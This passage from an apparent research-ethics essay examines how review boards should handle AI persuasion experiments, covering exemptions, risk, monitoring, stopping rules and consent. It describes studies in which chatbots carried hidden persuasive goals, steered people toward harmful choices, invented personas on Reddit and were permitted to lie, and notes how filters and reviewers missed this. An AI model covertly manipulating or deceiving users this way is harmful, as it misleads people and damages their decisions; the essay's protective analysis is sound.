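| No significant adverse lasting impact | A very small change in opinion | Probably, though the social media test is less clear |
| Not offensive or embarrassing | Some users would resent learning about the instruction | Doubtful |
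| Prior agreement to deception | Participants knew only that they might encounter persuasive information | Probably not |

The privacy condition is easy to underestimate because someone who uses an assistant for three months may ask it about debts, illness or trouble at work, and disclosing those questions could seriously harm them. In a comparable case, Columbia says identifiable interviews about immigration or abortion could be exempt but would need a limited review because of the political climate. Velez and colleagues do not report whether either university carried out such a review.

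The best argument that the intervention was brief enough for the exemption is that participants encountered very little persuasion. In a typical conversation where the stealth assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words. People whose assistant argued for the policy averaged 3.0 such conversations, and those whose assistant argued against it averaged 1.8. The average participant therefore read roughly 100 to 160 words of this material over eight weeks, or about a minute of reading. The regulation sets no time limit, and the recommendation that the intervention fit into a single day is only advice.

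On deception, a defender could say that the researchers withheld part of the purpose from participants but told them nothing false. The researchers had warned participants that they might encounter persuasive material, and participants agreed to take part on that basis. Some universities allow an exemption without prior agreement when researchers only withhold information.

The universities may also have had more freedom than the federal text suggests. Coefficient Giving, a private philanthropy, funded the experiment, and universities can create their own exemptions for research without federal support. The University of Utah's *Additional Exemption Categories for Non-Federally Supported Research* (2014) lists five such exemptions. Yale or Columbia could have relied on something similar, though this seems less likely at Columbia, which tells its researchers that deception can be exempt only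 under the benign behavioural intervention category and with prior agreement.

Basic income is a fairly safe subject because it divides Americans less sharply than abortion does, and a slight change of opinion about it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The researchers also had automatic alerts for unsafe conversations.

One argument against exempting this experiment is that it closely resembles the nursing home music example. In both, a mild influence operates in the background for weeks, and the advisory committee said that the music's mildness did not make it brief. Counting words also leaves out much of what the researchers did. They spent four weeks building familiarity and trust before introducing the hidden instruction, and then controlled an assistant that people used every week. The intervention and the data collection were hard to separate because the same conversations served as both.

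The consent form seems too vague to count as agreement to deception. Someone who reads that a study may include persuasive information might expect a political advertisement, but not necessarily that an assistant they use to plan holidays has instructions to argue against their opinions. The regulation requires prior agreement from subjects who will be "unaware of or misled regarding" the nature or purposes of the research, so calling this withholding does not help much. The researchers also took steps to hide the purpose. They put the instruction under the heading "Private confidential goals", and their default model did not reveal its instructions when they asked about them in tests.

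The tiny effect on opinion cannot justify the exemption either, because a committee has to decide before anyone knows the results. When the researchers planned the study, they expected nearly all of the stealth group to encounter basic income. They had also tested the two AI models on 1,000 people before the launch, and a single conversation moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

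The case against the exemption is stronger. The brevity requirement alone should have sent the experiment to expedited review, unless one of the universities had its own exemption that covered it. The risk was low, and an expedited reviewer could reasonably have approved the study. But that reviewer would have had to decide whether the researchers could leave the hidden goal out of the consent form, and would probably have asked how they planned to tell participants about it afterwards.

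Expedited review would also have given a committee more control over changes. The researchers wrote the final hidden instruction in the two days before assigning people to groups on 4 August. They used software to revise the wording until the assistant raised basic income often and naturally enough, and tested it on participants' earlier messages. Participants had been enrolling since 22 June, so neither committee can have seen the final wording when it first cleared the study. Velez and colleagues do not say whether they submitted it later, or whether they told the committees about the features they added in September to increase exposure. Columbia requires researchers to get approval for the final version of an interview guide before using it. Committees should treat a chatbot's instructions the same way, because they shape a conversation at least as much as an interview guide does.

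The overt conversation fits the exempt category much better than the stealth persuasion does. It was short, and participants could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Yet its effect on opinions was about ten times as large. A study can therefore meet the conditions for exemption and still strongly affect what people believe. Exempting such a study is reasonable if the main concern is influence that people cannot detect, but a committee that also worries about false or dangerous beliefs has to consider separately what the chatbot will argue and how persuasive it is likely to be.

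### The case for light review

Sending every persuasion experiment to a full committee would cause long delays. Columbia estimates that approval takes two to three months from submission for full review and one to two months for expedited review. Its staff generally handle exempt studies within ten business days of logging a complete application. A three-month delay would have pushed most of the stealth experiment past the November 2026 elections, after which voters may think about politics differently. AI companies also replace their models so quickly that a slow review can leave researchers testing a model that few people still use.

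Committee time is limited as well. The US National Science Foundation said in 2008 guidance that expedited review was meant to save administrative resources and let committees concentrate their meetings on studies with greater risks or ethical complexities. The same reasoning supports exemptions, because a committee that spends an evening on 20 harmless surveys about housing policy has less time to review a study of a chatbot that discusses suicide with its users.

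Most people who argue with a chatbot in a short survey experiment are unlikely to be harmed. Riley, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule*, called the benign behavioural intervention category the most relevant new exemption for behavioural and social scientists. According to a passage from the same article, quoted by the medical writer Evans, many laboratory studies of attitudes and learning that needed committee review before the 2017 revision can now avoid it. It would make little sense to deny a ten-minute debate this exemption because one debater is an AI model.

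This argument is much weaker for covert persuasion. The advisory committee said review adds little protection to studies in this category because the risk of harm is low and subjects have agreed in advance. If people have not agreed to be misled, the second reason does not apply, however small the risk.

A university can keep light review for ordinary studies and still make exceptions. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *2.6 Exempt Research* lets its regulatory office send an exempt study to the full committee if this would meaningfully improve the protection of the study's subjects. Other universities could use such a power for experiments in which a chatbot has a hidden goal, without slowing the review of other studies.

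### How committees differ

Universities interpret the rule on deception differently. Under Cal State East Bay's *Use of Deception in Research*, a study that uses deception can never be exempt. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) allows an exemption if participants agree beforehand to be deceived or to receive incomplete information, and otherwise sends the study to expedited review. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) adds that the withheld information must be unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part.

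Other universities are more lenient about withholding information. Texas A&M University's *Guidance and Procedures* (2023) lets a study that only withholds information be exempt without prior agreement, but requires prior agreement if the study gives people false information. Caltech's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024) and the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* make a similar distinction. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* requires prior agreement in both cases, but also accepts deception under the survey category and under an exemption of the university's own.

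Universities could therefore have reached different decisions about the stealth experiment, even if all of them had ignored its length. Arizona's policy would have required expedited review unless the researchers improved the consent form. At Charlotte, the researchers would have had to argue that participants would still have joined if they had known about the hidden instruction, and it is hard to believe that all of them would have. At Texas A&M, the decision would have depended on whether the committee thought that concealing the assistant's opinion gave participants false information or only incomplete information.

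Committees may apply these written policies more or less strictly than the wording suggests. A better test would be to send the same plan to many committees and compare their decisions. Medical researchers who run one study at many hospitals have long complained that local committees classify it differently, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an AI persuasion experiment. Yale and Columbia agreed about the stealth chatbot, but they may not have judged it independently. Columbia requires an outside collaborator on an exempt study to be covered by an exemption process at their own institution, and the second university to decide may have followed the first.

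Researchers could make these differences easier to see with almost no extra work. When they report an exemption, they could name the category and explain in a sentence or two how the study met any condition that was in doubt. For the stealth experiment, they would explain why eight weeks counted as brief and what participants had agreed not to know.

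## Judging the risks and watching for harm during the study

If a persuasion experiment isn't exempt, an American ethics committee has to decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Committees often make this judgement about drugs and medical procedures, where injuries are usually easy to recognise. Persuasion is harder to judge because researchers set out to change people's opinions, and it isn't obvious that this injures anyone.

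### When a changed opinion counts as harm

One answer is that a changed opinion is harmful only if it leaves the person worse off. People change their minds when they read good newspaper articles, and someone who drops a mistaken view after hearing better evidence is better off. On this view, a committee should look for bad consequences, such as wasted money or a refused vaccine. The EU's ban on manipulative AI takes roughly this approach, since it applies only where significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely.

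The other answer is that manipulating people harms them whatever the outcome, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. If a chatbot tricks a voter into supporting a sensible policy, the researchers who told it to do so have still wronged the voter.

Committees need both answers. The first is hard to apply to contested policies, because no committee can or should say whether supporting or opposing a universal basic income is the harmful opinion. The second doesn't distinguish a trick about which novel to read from a trick about whether to take insulin. A sensible committee would use the second answer to decide whether a study needs a special justification, and the first to decide how much protection the participants need. An accurate argument from a chatbot that is openly trying to persuade is usually harmless by either answer.

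### Counting the people affected

Which of these answers a committee chooses can reverse its ranking of two studies. In the stealth chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of hidden persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point, while one overt conversation produced a shift of 21 points. The table applies those estimates to 1,000 people in each condition.

| Per 1,000 people | Stealth persuasion | Overt conversation |
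|---|---|---|
| Net number who move to the chatbot's side | 10 | 210 |
| 95% confidence interval | 16 fewer to 37 more | 169 to 249 more |
| Number still changed months later, on a rough assumption | 1 or 2 | About 31 |
| People whose chatbot had instructions to persuade them covertly | 1,000 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the effects fade to about 15% of their original size, as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up survey. Their topics and measure were different, so this is only a guide. The figures are also net, so if some people moved away from the chatbot's position while others moved towards it, more than 210 changed their minds.

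A committee will worry far more about the overt conversation if it counts changed opinions, but more about the stealth persuasion if it counts people subjected to a hidden attempt, even though that attempt mostly failed.

The next step is to judge how much each change matters. If the question were on a real ballot, 210 votes might decide a village election but would rarely decide a statewide one. The same 1-point shift among ten million users of a commercial assistant would be 100,000 people. That is a reason to study the technology, but it isn't a risk of the study. Under the Common Rule, committees should leave the long-range effects of applying research findings out of the risk assessment.

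These averages say nothing about rare, serious injuries. One participant in 1,000 could have a terrible conversation without visibly changing either estimate.

### An experiment with right and wrong answers

Researchers can identify harm more easily when they decide beforehand which choice is bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. About half made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

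Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. Its scoring system awarded it 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt, false urgency and invented evidence. All three received the participant's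 personality scores.

| Chatbot | Financial: shifted to a harmful option | Financial: shifted to the good option | Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional: shifted to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

In the financial scenarios, the manipulative chatbot produced about 331 more harmful shifts per 1,000 decisions than the neutral one. That number somewhat overstates the damage, because it includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. The figure comes from the paper's results, and the abstract gives a slightly different one.

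Giving the chatbot a list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people shifted to a harmful option. A committee therefore can't make a study like this safe by deleting the tactics from the chatbot's instructions, because the hidden goal is enough to shift people toward harmful options.

The safeguards were fairly good. The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the study, and nobody spent real money on the products. The researchers excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness. Afterwards they told participants the study's true purpose, explained which option was best and why others could be harmful, and invited them to get in touch about any ill effects.

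The emotional scenarios were hypothetical but still carried risk. A participant with low self-esteem who played a character with low self-esteem might have taken the chatbot's advice personally, and one of the options was self-blame. The published results include no measure of distress. The screening relied on people reporting their own illnesses, and because it excluded those who did, we can learn little from the results about the people most likely to be hurt.

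### Who is exposed to which harm

Sabour and colleagues tested more than 20 characteristics to find out who was easiest to manipulate. People with lower self-esteem made worse financial choices, but with that many characteristics tested, one result of this strength could easily be chance. Committees don't yet have a reliable personality test for excluding vulnerable participants, but they can still work out who is exposed to each kind of harm.

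A lasting false belief is most likely when participants know little about the subject and have no reason to check what they hear. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on what people thought scientists believed was still more than half its original size eight weeks after the first survey, while its effect on their overall attitude had shrunk to about a third. Since the science is mixed, it isn't clear that these people ended up with a false belief, but a study that measures only general attitudes could miss one. Researchers can try to correct false beliefs afterwards, though a committee shouldn't assume that they will succeed.

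People can often return a purchase, but they can't take back a vote after polling day. Undecided voters close to an election and buyers who can't afford a mistake are most at risk. There is good evidence that chatbots can change what people do with small sums, including the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment. Evidence about large purchases and real votes is much more limited, partly because researchers have avoided causing such harm. Small harms also matter because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, they could add up to a large harm to society.

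Studies have rarely measured distress, so the lack of reported injuries is not very reassuring. People who are isolated, in crisis or personally affected by the topic are probably most at risk. A covert field experiment can't screen them out, because its subjects never apply to take part. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that linked a chatbot's emotionally coercive messages to the suicide of a Belgian user. One case outside research doesn't show how common such injuries are, but it is a reason to plan for serious harm that is too rare to appear in a pilot.

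Profiling can harm people's privacy even if the data never leak. The Reddit users lost control over what strangers inferred about them, and those who posted under pseudonyms to keep part of their lives separate had the most to lose. A chatbot can also draw out information that no questionnaire asked for, and researchers may then read it, since common tools let them. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a chat window for online surveys with a dashboard where researchers can inspect conversations while the study is running. The committee should know who can log in to such a dashboard.

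Researchers can easily forget bystanders because they don't collect data from them. A private chat usually has no bystanders, but anyone can read a public forum. In a comment reproduced by 404 Media, the AI posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and said that he was "not especially traumatized" and that women suffer more from sexual trauma. A real survivor reading this couldn't have known the story was invented. The CMV Mod Team also lists a comment that accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The Reddit team measured only whether the person who started the discussion was persuaded, so its results can't show how such comments affected other readers.

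Loss of trust can spread beyond the people who encountered a bot. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for online mental health support, worried about "authorship spillover", in which readers start to doubt every reply, including those written without AI. This is a prediction by people who know such communities, not a measured effect, but it fits the reaction on r/ChangeMyView. Support groups are especially vulnerable because members need to believe that someone cares about them.

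Some evidence points the other way. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people in the stealth group were less willing to recommend the assistant to a friend, but they trusted it about as much as the other participants did. None of these experiments appears to have measured whether people became less willing to join another study, though that question would be easy to add.

### Approving a prompt instead of a script

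In older persuasion experiments, an ethics committee could read the leaflet or the actor's script. In a chatbot experiment, the committee approves a prompt, from which the model writes something different for each participant. The model may invent a statistic or a personal story. A participant may also mention wanting to die while the model is arguing with them about social media.

Even careful researchers can misjudge how a prompt will work. Velez and colleagues wrote mirror-image instructions for a chatbot to argue for or against basic income. In an early test, the chatbot raised the subject in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for the policy and 2 of 40 when arguing against it. The researchers revised the wording until the figures were 30% and 23% in 100 new test conversations. In live use, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Part of the gap may be because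 the tests replayed messages from weeks when participants were doing set tasks, including research on economic data.

That error made the study milder than planned, but a similar one could make another study harsher. The chatbot's words also depend on more than the prompt. Participants in this experiment could choose between two AI models, and either could bring in material from the web. Committees should therefore approve the prompt, the model version, its settings and its access to other tools, and ask the researchers to report any change.

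A prompt can include instructions for emergencies. In the social media test, the prompt told the model to stop advocating if a user seemed distressed, respond with empathy, point the person to help and never discourage professional care. Every prompt that asks a model to persuade people should include similar instructions. But they work only if the model recognises the crisis, and some people in trouble don't say so plainly.

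### Checking the conversations

Pilot transcripts are the best place to start because they let the committee read what the prompt produces. They reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 100 randomly chosen conversations contain no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. (Dividing three by the number of clean conversations gives the approximate upper end of a 95% confidence interval.) At that rate, the stealth group's 92,308 conversations would include nearly 2,800 dangerous ones. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean transcripts. Researchers can produce that many with simulated users, but simulated users may not behave like frightened or lonely people.

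Output filters check each reply before the participant sees it. They are fast enough for a live chat, but they catch only what they were set up to detect. Velez and colleagues used a second AI model to detect clumsy mentions of basic income and delete the paragraph if it came at the end of a reply, which made the persuasion harder to notice. A committee reviewing a study with an output filter should ask what the filter removes. A filter for abusive language won't catch an invented fact stated politely, and one that checks replies individually may miss pressure that builds up over an hour.

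Human checking before delivery is slower. It was practical for the Reddit team, which posted 10 to 15 comments a day, but less so for the stealth group, which had about 1,600 conversations a day. The Reddit team said it read every comment before posting, yet it let through hundreds of false identities because the wording alone didn't reveal the harm. A comment about a Hispanic wife and her family's immigration history would be acceptable from someone with such a wife, but this one was deceptive because a machine wrote it.

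The reviewers knew this, so they could have spotted every false autobiography immediately. But the planned prompt quoted by Willison allowed invented personas, so a reviewer working from it would have thought the AI was following its instructions when it invented the wife. *How Far Did They Go?* reports that 64.7% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, based on AI-generated labels. A simple rule against invented experience would have blocked most of what the team posted. Reviewers need a written list of reasons to reject a message, and at least one reviewer should have no stake in the experiment's success.

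Live alerts are more useful for emergencies. Velez and colleagues had them, but don't report how many they received or how quickly anyone answered. An overnight alert does little good if everyone is asleep, so the plan should specify who is on duty and what that person may do. Alerts also miss users who become upset and simply close the window.

A lack of complaints from participants is weak evidence that manipulation isn't happening. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, at least three quarters of the people in every group called their chatbot helpful, including the groups it was steering towards harmful choices. When participants described their impressions, between 8% and 29% of those in the manipulated groups mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies and found that they often overlooked flattery and other tactics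 that resembled ordinary chatbot politeness.

### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule states in advance what will end a conversation, an experimental condition or the whole study. Without one, researchers have to decide whether to stop when they have already spent the money and want the results. The Reddit team had a clear warning when the platform hid most of the team's accounts, but it kept using the rest for months. A rule to pause the study if the platform acted against the accounts would have sent the plan back to the committee before most of the comments were posted.

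For a study with a hidden persuasive goal, the rules could be quite short:

- End the persuasion, but not the help, as soon as a participant mentions self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency.
- Pause the condition if a weekly random sample of 200 conversations contains more than two serious invented facts, or any advice that could cause physical injury.
- Pause the study if an alert goes unanswered for longer than the agreed time, if the model changes without notice, or if the platform objects.

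The numbers are only illustrations, and a study about medicines should have stricter ones than a study about novels. Someone outside the research team should read the sample and have the authority to pause the study. Drug trials often use an independent monitoring committee for this, but one experienced colleague would probably be enough for a short survey experiment.

Researchers also need a working off switch. In the software described by Bermudez Schettino and colleagues, deactivating a project cuts off all participants at once. The finer controls over access and cost are off by default, and anyone who obtains the chat's web address may be able to use it outside the study, possibly without having consented or been screened. The team should test the switch before recruitment and decide what participants will see when their conversation is cut off.

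Stopping rules work badly for harms that appear slowly. A false belief may affect a decision months after the last message, and a forum may lose members only when the experiment becomes public. Researchers also cannot apply a stopping rule to a harm they do not measure. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week during the stealth persuasion, so a question about distress would have added little work and given them data to act on.

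The Common Rule requires adequate monitoring for participants' safety where appropriate, and institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems to the committee. Exempt studies generally don't have to meet either requirement. Yale and Columbia had exempted the stealth experiment, so its live alerts were probably the researchers' own choice. Another team with the same exemption could have run the same hidden prompt for eight weeks without monitoring participants' safety.

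## Consent when the study depends on surprise or deception

Monitoring can limit harm once a persuasion experiment is under way, but only consent lets people stay out of it altogether. Researchers often want to withhold information people would normally get before agreeing, such as the chatbot's goal or the fact that it is a chatbot. Whether a committee should allow this depends partly on how much disclosure would change the results, which several experiments have measured. Telling people they are talking to an AI has had inconsistent effects, but telling them it may be trying to persuade them has roughly halved its influence on their political opinions.

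### What participants can refuse

Suppose researchers want to pay people to chat for 15 minutes with an AI model that argues against their view of rent control. The most open choice is full disclosure:

> You will chat for 15 minutes with an AI system. We have instructed it to argue against your opinion on rent control, and it may leave out facts that help your side. You can stop at any time and we will still pay you.

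Participants who read a consent form that states the topic and methods of persuasion can refuse that particular attempt. They may be willing to argue with a machine about rent control but not about abortion, or to hear selected facts but not invented ones.

A general warning leaves out the specific goal:

> You will chat with an AI system about a political issue. People can instruct these systems to be persuasive, and the systems' answers are sometimes one-sided. After the chat, we will tell you what instructions this system had.

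Participants who are told only that an AI might try to influence them can refuse to talk with it, but they can't object to the topic or the direction of its argument because they don't know what those will be.

With authorised deception, participants agree in advance to be misled:

> We need to mislead some participants to answer our research question. We may tell you things that are untrue about the purpose of the study or who you are talking to. We will explain everything at the end, and you can then ask us to delete your answers. Please take part only if you accept this.

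If a consent form mentions deception, people can refuse to be deceived at all, though they can't refuse the particular lie. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to warn participants that a study involves inaccurate descriptions or deceptive procedures. But its sample text tells them only that the form leaves out some information about the research question. Someone reading that text might expect the form to omit the hypothesis, but probably wouldn't expect a false statement about who they are chatting with.

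A less open option is to give people a false cover story without telling them that the study involves deception. Researchers might describe the rent control study as a test of whether the chatbot writes clearly. People can refuse the chat, but they don't know that it is meant to persuade them or that they are being deceived. If researchers don't ask for consent at all, as on Reddit, people can ignore a comment but don't know that they are in an experiment.

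Oregon State University tells its researchers that deception is generally unacceptable if participants might have declined had they known the true purpose. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every large study that uses deception, because a few people in a thousand would decline nearly anything. A committee could apply the test more sensibly by having the researchers describe the study fully to 100 other people from the same recruitment website and ask whether they would take part. If nearly all of them would, the deception takes little away from participants, but if a third would refuse, the researchers are recruiting people by withholding information that would lead many of them to decline.

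### When a committee may waive consent

Under the Common Rule, researchers who want to leave something out of the consent process need the committee to alter the usual requirements, and those who want to skip consent need a full waiver. For either one, the committee must find and document that the study meets the conditions in section 46.116(f)(3), which HHS (2018) publishes with the rest of the rule:

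- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
- If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably carry it out without having that information in identifiable form.
- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

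These conditions are still current, since the update in the Federal Register (2024) made no substantive amendments. The revised rule added the condition about identifiable information, and COGR's *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* highlights it for universities. Oregon State's guidance still lists only the other four, so a researcher who relies on local guidance could miss this condition.

An alteration, unlike a waiver, can't remove the rule's general requirements for consent, which include giving people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding. If a reasonable person would want to know that a chatbot is allowed to lie, then on a strict reading the committee would have to grant a waiver for researchers to withhold that fact.

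The Common Rule probably did not apply to the Reddit experiment, but the experiment is a good test of the conditions because reasonable reviewers would disagree about whether it met some of them.

The version of the experiment with invented personas should have failed the minimal-risk condition. The case for minimal risk is that people on a debating forum already expect arguments and the occasional lie. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, objects that researchers who consider covert AI persuasion dangerous enough to study can't simply assume that their own does little harm. The team could answer that the danger comes from large campaigns with bad intentions, while its experiment was small and well meant. That answer is fair for comments about house prices, but not for an AI posing as a trauma counsellor. Trott also points out that the team's registered plan allowed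 someone to check each comment "before or shortly after its publication". A committee that read the plan would have known that a harmful comment could appear before anyone had checked it, although the team later said that it had checked every comment before posting.

Reviewers could differ more about practicability. Labeling every comment probably would have made the study unworkable, as the researchers claimed, but asking for consent does not require labels. The team could have recruited forum members for a six-month study of online debate, told them it would withhold some details until the end, and replied only to their posts. This would have been slower, and volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users. Other members would still have read the comments, so this approach would have reduced the problem without removing it. The rule does not define "practicably", so one reviewer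 could accept these difficulties as a reason for a waiver, while another could call them an inconvenience and ask for a small trial with volunteers first.

The condition about identifiable information may not apply, because Reddit posts are public. In the Common Rule, private information roughly means information that people reasonably expect nobody to record or make public. A reviewer could reply that people who post about football and rent don't expect a stranger to compile 100 posts into a profile of their ethnicity and politics. If the condition does apply, only the test of personalisation could meet it, because the rest of the study did not need profiles.

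The design fails most clearly on rights and welfare. The forum banned undisclosed AI, so its members had good reason to think they were not being exposed to it, and the lack of consent took away their only chance to refuse the profiling and deception. Users in the EU probably also had a legal right to learn about the profiling, at least after the data collection. A defender could say that the forum's rule creates no legal right and that most comments left nobody worse off, but the committee must positively find that the waiver will not adversely affect people, and it is hard to see what evidence could have supported that finding here.

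The team planned to tell the forum about the experiment afterwards, which would have partly met the condition about later information. The design still fails, because a study has to meet every condition that applies to it. Without the personas and the profiling, the experiment would have been much easier to defend, but it would still have broken the forum's ban.

Review committees find these judgements hard in less controversial cases too. In 2013, a federal advisory committee told HHS that review committees struggled to decide whether and how to apply an earlier version of the conditions when researchers asked for a full waiver.

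### Three studies that withheld something

Most researchers who use deception get some form of consent, so the argument is about what the consent covered. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for advice about everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and online privacy. For some, the model had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it, and could choose from manipulative tactics that included guilt and fear. For others, it had a hidden goal of helping the user or no hidden goal. The harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that people shifted towards the harmful belief.

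Shen and colleagues describe this in their ethics statement as "authorized deception", but their consent form does not support that description. In the form, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI system, that they might see "mild persuasive language", and that they would not be told all the details of the study until the end. Participants did not agree to an assistant that might work against their interests. The researchers also called the conversation a "fictional everyday scenario", even though some of the chatbots received a profile based on participants' real answers about personality, income and relationships, and participants picked the question themselves, so a lonely person could choose the one about loneliness.

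The researchers were careful to keep to non-extreme topics, debrief everyone and let people withdraw their data. But they could have made the deception authorised by adding one sentence to the consent form, warning that the assistant might have a hidden goal that was not in the participant's interest. Every group would have read the same warning, so the researchers could still have compared them.

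*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the study, GPT-5 tried to change people's agreement with a claim, and participants rated their agreement again after each message. The on-screen instructions reproduced in the paper told them they would be talking with "another participant", and according to the ethics statement, the researchers revealed the AI after the experiment. According to an appendix, however, participants knew they would have a persuasive dialogue with an AI system. The on-screen text may be left over from another version of the study, since the appendix also includes instructions for human persuaders. If so, some people may have read in the consent form that they would talk to an AI, and shortly afterwards on screen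 that they would talk to another participant. A committee can catch this kind of mistake by reading the consent form and the screens together.

A bigger problem is that Moore and colleagues told GPT-5 that the user had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception, but their ethics statement does not mention an agreement to be lied to. The statement covers informed consent, the right to stop and a warning about contentious content. They also told the model that it could lie if this made its side more persuasive. The waiver may well exist, but the Zurich team told its model about consent that nobody had given, so committees should check any claim about consent in a prompt against the actual form.

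In 106 of the conversations, the stakes were also higher than in a debate about social media, because the subject was a real decision in the participant's own life. The researchers required the decision to be morally or emotionally weighty but safe to discuss, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The model argued against whichever way the person was leaning, apparently with the same permission to lie. Someone might accept being lied to about whether social media makes people stupid but still object to being lied to about whether to resign. Any authorisation of deception should therefore include a warning that the lies may concern the participant's own decision.

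*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a more explicit lie with a better justification. To find out whether people argue differently with a machine, Tomaino and his co-author told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with another participant. An AI wrote all the replies. The researchers were testing the effect of the false belief, so they could not have disclosed it beforehand. Authorised deception might also have weakened the test, because people who expect a lie are more likely to doubt that their partner is human. Little was at stake, since participants discussed matters of opinion such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

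An ethics committee should worry more about the other two studies than about Tomaino's, even though Tomaino's involved the most blatant lie. In those two, people could have made worse decisions about their own lives, and the researchers could have told them more and still run the experiment.

### Whether disclosure changes the results

Researchers who argue that consent would spoil an experiment often fail to distinguish three things a participant might know: that they are in a study, that their partner is an AI, and what the AI is trying to do. Recent experiments have tested the effects of knowing the last two.

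In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of them held. They told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but told some participants that the chatbot was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker instead of an expert.

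In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw that notice plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, including one to hide the aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present evidence selectively.

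| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Change in participants' views, on scales from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Partner described as an AI or an expert | No significant difference (overall drop of about 10 points for conspiracy theories, 5 for other beliefs) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Partner described as an AI or a human | Drop of 7 points with the AI label, 13 with the human label |
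| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI notice or nothing | Shift of 13.1 points with the notice, 12.6 without |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI notice plus aim and instructions, or nothing | Shift of 6.3 points with the disclosure, 12.6 without |
| Orchinik and Rand | Warning about persuasion or nothing | Shift 48% smaller with a warning (95% interval 37% to 60%) |

Contrary to Ballot and colleagues, Tomaino found that participants were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. He gives no effect sizes in his own account of the studies. His explanation is that people resist less because they see little point in arguing with a machine that can't change its mind. In the COVID-19 study, people found the supposed AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom than the supposed human. Each explanation could be right for different topics, because an opinion about exercise is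 much less personal than a belief about a pandemic.

Some participants also suspected the deception. Of those whom Boissin and colleagues told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human. Excluding them may have exaggerated the advantage of the human label, although the difference remained in the other checks.

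Researchers can't assume that mentioning the AI will ruin a study, because participants in an ordinary chat window may already know they are talking to one. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no notice. Hiding the AI is easier to justify when the partner's apparent identity is the research question, or when researchers are comparing AI with human persuaders and want both groups to have the same expectations.

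Revealing the aim makes a much bigger difference. The two experiments that tested this used different warnings, countries and AI models, and both found that persuasion fell by about half. That figure is a rough estimate. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. Participants who know that someone is trying to persuade them may also understate how much their views changed to avoid looking gullible, so the warnings could reduce actual persuasion by less than the results suggest.

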